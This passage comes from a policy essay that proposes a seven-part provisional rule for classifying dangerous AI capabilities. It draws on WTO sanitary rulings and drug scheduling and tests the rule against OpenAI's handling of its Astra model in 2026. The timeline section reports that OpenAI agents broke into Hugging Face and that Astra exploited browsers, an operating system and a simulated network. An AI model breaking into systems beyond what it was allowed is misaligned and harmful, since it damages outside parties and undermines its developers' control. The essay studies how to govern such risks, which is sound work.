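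In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the United States challenged a Japanese rule on fruit that might carry the codling moth, an orchard pest. Japan accepted fumigated fruit, but exporters had to prove again that fumigation worked for each new variety. The Appellate Body ruled against Japan because the information Japan had collected didn't address whether varieties differed in a way that affected fumigation. Japan had also not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time, although the missing information would have been relatively easy to get.

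That ruling would expose a weakness in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which did not require the yearly review of the ASL-3 safeguards to cover whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. Like Japan, Anthropic could have gathered a lot of information without addressing the question that justified the measure.

*Japan – Apples* (2003) limits when a country can use Article 5.7. Japan had restricted American apples because of fire blight, a bacterial disease that scientists had studied for generations. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk, so remaining uncertainty was not enough. In a 2008 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body accepted that evidence can become insufficient again when new research casts doubt on earlier conclusions.

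Applied to AI, this would let a developer classify a model provisionally if nobody had a good test for the capability. A developer whose thorough tests all pointed to low risk would have to clear the model, but could reconsider if someone found a better way to bring out the model's abilities. A developer that said "we cannot rule it out" would then be making a claim about the available evidence, which outsiders could dispute.

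The treaty has two drawbacks as a model for AI rules. It doesn't define "reasonable period", so a government learns that it has waited too long only when it loses a case. And only governments can bring cases, usually on behalf of exporters who have lost sales. The treaty therefore works much better against too much restriction than against too little, and an AI rule has to guard against both.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026, and their critics

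Anthropic responded to its unclear thresholds by reducing what it promised to do alone. In February 2026, it wrote that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, citing a RAND report that called the most demanding security standard "currently not possible". It planned to propose a "regulatory ladder" of government policies that become stricter as the risk grows.

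Anthropic's new policy rarely requires outside review of its Risk Reports. According to Williams and Freund, the requirement applies only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, elite research teams. They suggested that Anthropic commit to working with outside reviewers, which would encourage suitable organisations to form. They also suggested that it require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

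OpenAI kept its thresholds but began to rely on them less. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning or evaluations involving tools on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a new model with a familiar one is probably easier than deciding whether it fits a written description of danger.

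In September 2026, the Michael Dukakis Institute proposed a public registry of AI systems that have crossed significant capability thresholds. For each system, it would list the evaluations behind the classification, the tools the system can use and the safeguards it needs. The institute praised OpenAI's disclosures about Astra but objected that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Nobody outside the company could tell how that rating compares with another developer's.

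In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies rather than models, according to characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development. A company's spending is easier to measure than a model's capabilities and doesn't need reassessing with every release. But regulators can't tell from spending which safeguards a particular model needs, and a spending test could miss a small company with a dangerous model. The entity-based approach seems better suited to deciding which companies must follow a rule than to deciding when a model needs stronger protection.

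In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly against restriction. They wrote that governments should be wary of drastic measures against speculative risks, that limits on the spread of AI are hard to enforce, and that concentrating the technology in a few hands makes society more fragile. They preferred making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against attacks from any source.

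Cybersecurity offers some support for their view. Defenders sometimes build a working demonstration of an attack to decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of such tasks under its ordinary safeguards, compared with 92 per cent for users in the vetted programme Daybreak Blue. The ordinary safeguards therefore block nearly all of this useful work. But a temporary restriction can also give defenders time they need to repair their systems, so resilience and precaution don't have to be alternatives.

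### A provisional rule in seven parts

The rule below draws on published recommendations and existing practice, but the way it combines them and all its time limits are inferences from the drug control record and Article 5.7.

1. **Trigger.** The developer publishes in advance the test results and kinds of real incident that lead to provisional classification.
2. **Missing evidence.** When it classifies a model, it lists the questions it can't answer and the studies that could answer them.
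3. **Burdens.** It sets several grades of restriction in advance and chooses the lightest one that deals with the risk.
4. **Review.** It reviews the classification within 90 days and may renew it once. If it misses a deadline, the safeguards continue and it can't release a more capable model with the same risk. After the renewal, it must withdraw the classification, confirm it, or make the safeguards a standing requirement.
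5. **Advice.** Before it loosens a restriction, including by releasing the model, a body that doesn't sell the model has 30 days from the original classification to publish advice. For later changes, the 30 days run from the developer's request.
6. **Derived models.** A model trained from the classified one inherits the classification until tests show that it is no more capable than a model already fully assessed at a lower level.
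7. **Public record.** A register shows each classification, its outcome and any change to the threshold.

A written trigger lets outsiders check whether the developer has followed its own rule, much as a defendant can hold DEA to the three statutory factors. OpenAI came close to this with its pass marks for High capability in cybersecurity. But tests go out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the tests it used for High because models had become too good at them. A developer should therefore update the tests on a schedule, but not while a classification is open. Treating incidents as a trigger would help if the tests failed to detect a danger.

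The list of missing evidence is based on the duty in Article 5.7 to seek more information. The closest example in drug control is from 2016, when Britain renewed its ban on the methylphenidate relatives so that its advisers could collect specific missing data. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether a developer is investigating or just waiting. A detailed list might help attackers or tempt a developer to train its model to pass the tests, so the public version should describe the questions and leave out the test material.

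Graded requirements would avoid the worst feature of US temporary scheduling, which applies Schedule I controls however weak the evidence is. Britain's milder temporary orders are a partial precedent, and OpenAI has also graded its restrictions. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the company first previewed that model to a small vetted group at the US government's request. During the Astra restrictions, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first so that this research could resume before other work.

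Flexibility also lets a developer choose a restriction too weak to matter. Setting the grades of restriction in advance limits this risk, but Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for distant thresholds because it found the practice too rigid. The grades should therefore cover only the next threshold, where the developer already has a fair idea of what its safeguards can do.

The 90-day limit is much shorter than the one or two years allowed for drugs because models are replaced faster than drugs. OpenAI settled Astra's status in 25 days, and Google settled Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's in under four months. Good studies can take longer. The results of the large laboratory trial of novices, for example, took far longer than 90 days to appear. A developer can renew once while it waits for results, and allowing only one renewal should prevent a repeat of the seven years of extensions for fentanyl-related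 substances. A standing requirement for the safeguards would at least make clear that the precaution no longer depends on an investigation.

Drug control has long used outside advice. The US Department of Health and Human Services and Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs both assess substances they don't sell. An AI rule could let a developer impose restrictions immediately on its own judgement but require it to get outside advice before loosening them, when its commercial interest is most likely to affect its decision. The developer could reject the advice if it published its reasons.

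Independent experts can also be wrong. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the UK AI Security Institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". A review body with few staff could also delay every release. The 30-day limit addresses this by letting the developer proceed if no advice arrives, and the register would record that nobody outside had reviewed the decision.

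The rule on derived models borrows from class-wide drug controls, but it needs a way to exempt individual models, because some substances in the fentanyl class had little or no opioid activity. Japan's fruit rule is a warning against requiring full testing of every variant without evidence that the differences matter. Comparing a model with one already assessed requires fewer resources. OpenAI used automated tests to place GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below Critical. On recently disclosed software flaws, GPT-6 Sol had a success rate of 5.5 per cent and Luna zero, compared with 31.5 per cent for Astra.

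Even so, a model's name is a poor guide to its classification. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical eight weeks after publishing that assessment. An inherited classification has to be based on how the developer trained the model, which perhaps only the developer knows.

The DEA's public list of scheduling actions made it possible to count how often temporary orders end with a drug uncontrolled. An AI register would allow the same count, but it could make cautious developers look worse than those that never classify anything. It should therefore also include decisions not to classify models that came close. This would create more work, but part of the purpose is to expose doubtful judgements. Developers could still withhold details that would help attackers.

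| Part | Recommended or already used | Inferred from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's pass marks for High in cybersecurity | Counting real incidents; freezing the tests while a classification is open |
| Missing evidence | Article 5.7, for food and plant safety | Applying the duty to AI models |
| Burdens | OpenAI's staged access | Setting the grades in advance |
| Review | Anthropic's reports every three to six months | The 90-day limit, single renewal and default |
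| Advice | Williams and Freund favour more outside review | Requiring it before a restriction loosens; the 30-day limit |
| Derived models | Class-wide drug controls | Inheritance, with an exit by comparison |
| Public record | Michael Dukakis Institute | Including decisions not to classify |

A developer could adopt all of this without a new law. If it wrote the rule into its published framework, California's SB 53 would require it to comply. The rule would not bind developers that declined to adopt it, however, and a company that adopted it alone could be at a disadvantage.

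### Astra under the proposed rule

The rule would have changed some of what OpenAI did with Astra, but less than one might expect.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | The incident would have triggered provisional classification of the models involved |
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical and restricted work on Astra | The same restrictions, with published test results, a list of missing evidence and a review date of 5 November |
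| 18 August | OpenAI announced changes to its framework | Any new threshold would have had to wait until Astra's classification was settled |
| 1 September | OpenAI found that Astra met Critical | The same finding, with unanswered questions listed in the register |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra | Release after outside advice, or on 6 September if none arrived |
| 22 September | OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | If OpenAI had trained them from Astra, it would have had to show why they did not inherit its rating |

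The first change would have come in July, when an incident trigger would have required an answer on whether the attack met the definition of Critical. OpenAI responded to the attack by stopping some models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. But it didn't publicly classify the models involved, and outsiders who thought the attack met the definition had no way to get an answer.

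On 7 August, OpenAI said only that Astra's performance was "strong enough" that it could not rule out Critical. It could have listed the missing evidence by using the two routes in its definition of Critical. OpenAI needed to know how many well-protected systems Astra could break into unaided, and whether Astra could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given a general goal.

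The tests behind the September finding only partly answered the first question. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into an operating system within 12 hours. The outside tester Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the testers chose different targets. A register would have listed the difference beside the finding, with a request that OpenAI explain it.

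The second question would have stayed open at least until December, when the UK institute reported that both the original Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its simulated company network. That result supplied some of the missing evidence, but it would have been little help in deciding whether to release Astra, because the institute ran the test with the safeguards off. An outside adviser would have had to examine whether the safeguards could withstand attack. Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio both completed tests of Astra in time for its release, so useful outside work in 30 days looks feasible, though a full review of the safeguards might be harder. If the adviser had used all its time, Astra would have been released three days later than it was.

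OpenAI found no clear improvement in cybersecurity in GPT-6 Sol over GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already assessed at High, and Luna did worse. If both models came from Astra, this comparison would probably have been enough to release them from Astra's classification. But the outside adviser would also have had to review it, which could have delayed two less capable models by up to 30 days. That is a long delay for a small gain in safety, and an adviser should be able to approve such cases within a few days.

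The review date would have mattered much more for biology than for Astra's cybersecurity rating, which OpenAI settled long before 5 November, so the date would have made no difference to it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, so the first review would have fallen on 15 October and the renewal would have ended on 13 January 2026. When OpenAI released Astra, 413 days after that first designation, it was still giving its models the High rating as a precaution. It wrote that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" but gave no date for settling the question.

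In November, OpenAI stated that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology. Mowshowitz noted that results on the tests for that level had fallen slightly, so better scores don't explain the firmer wording. Under the proposed rule, OpenAI would have had to say which evidence had settled the question, or admit that it had made a precaution permanent.
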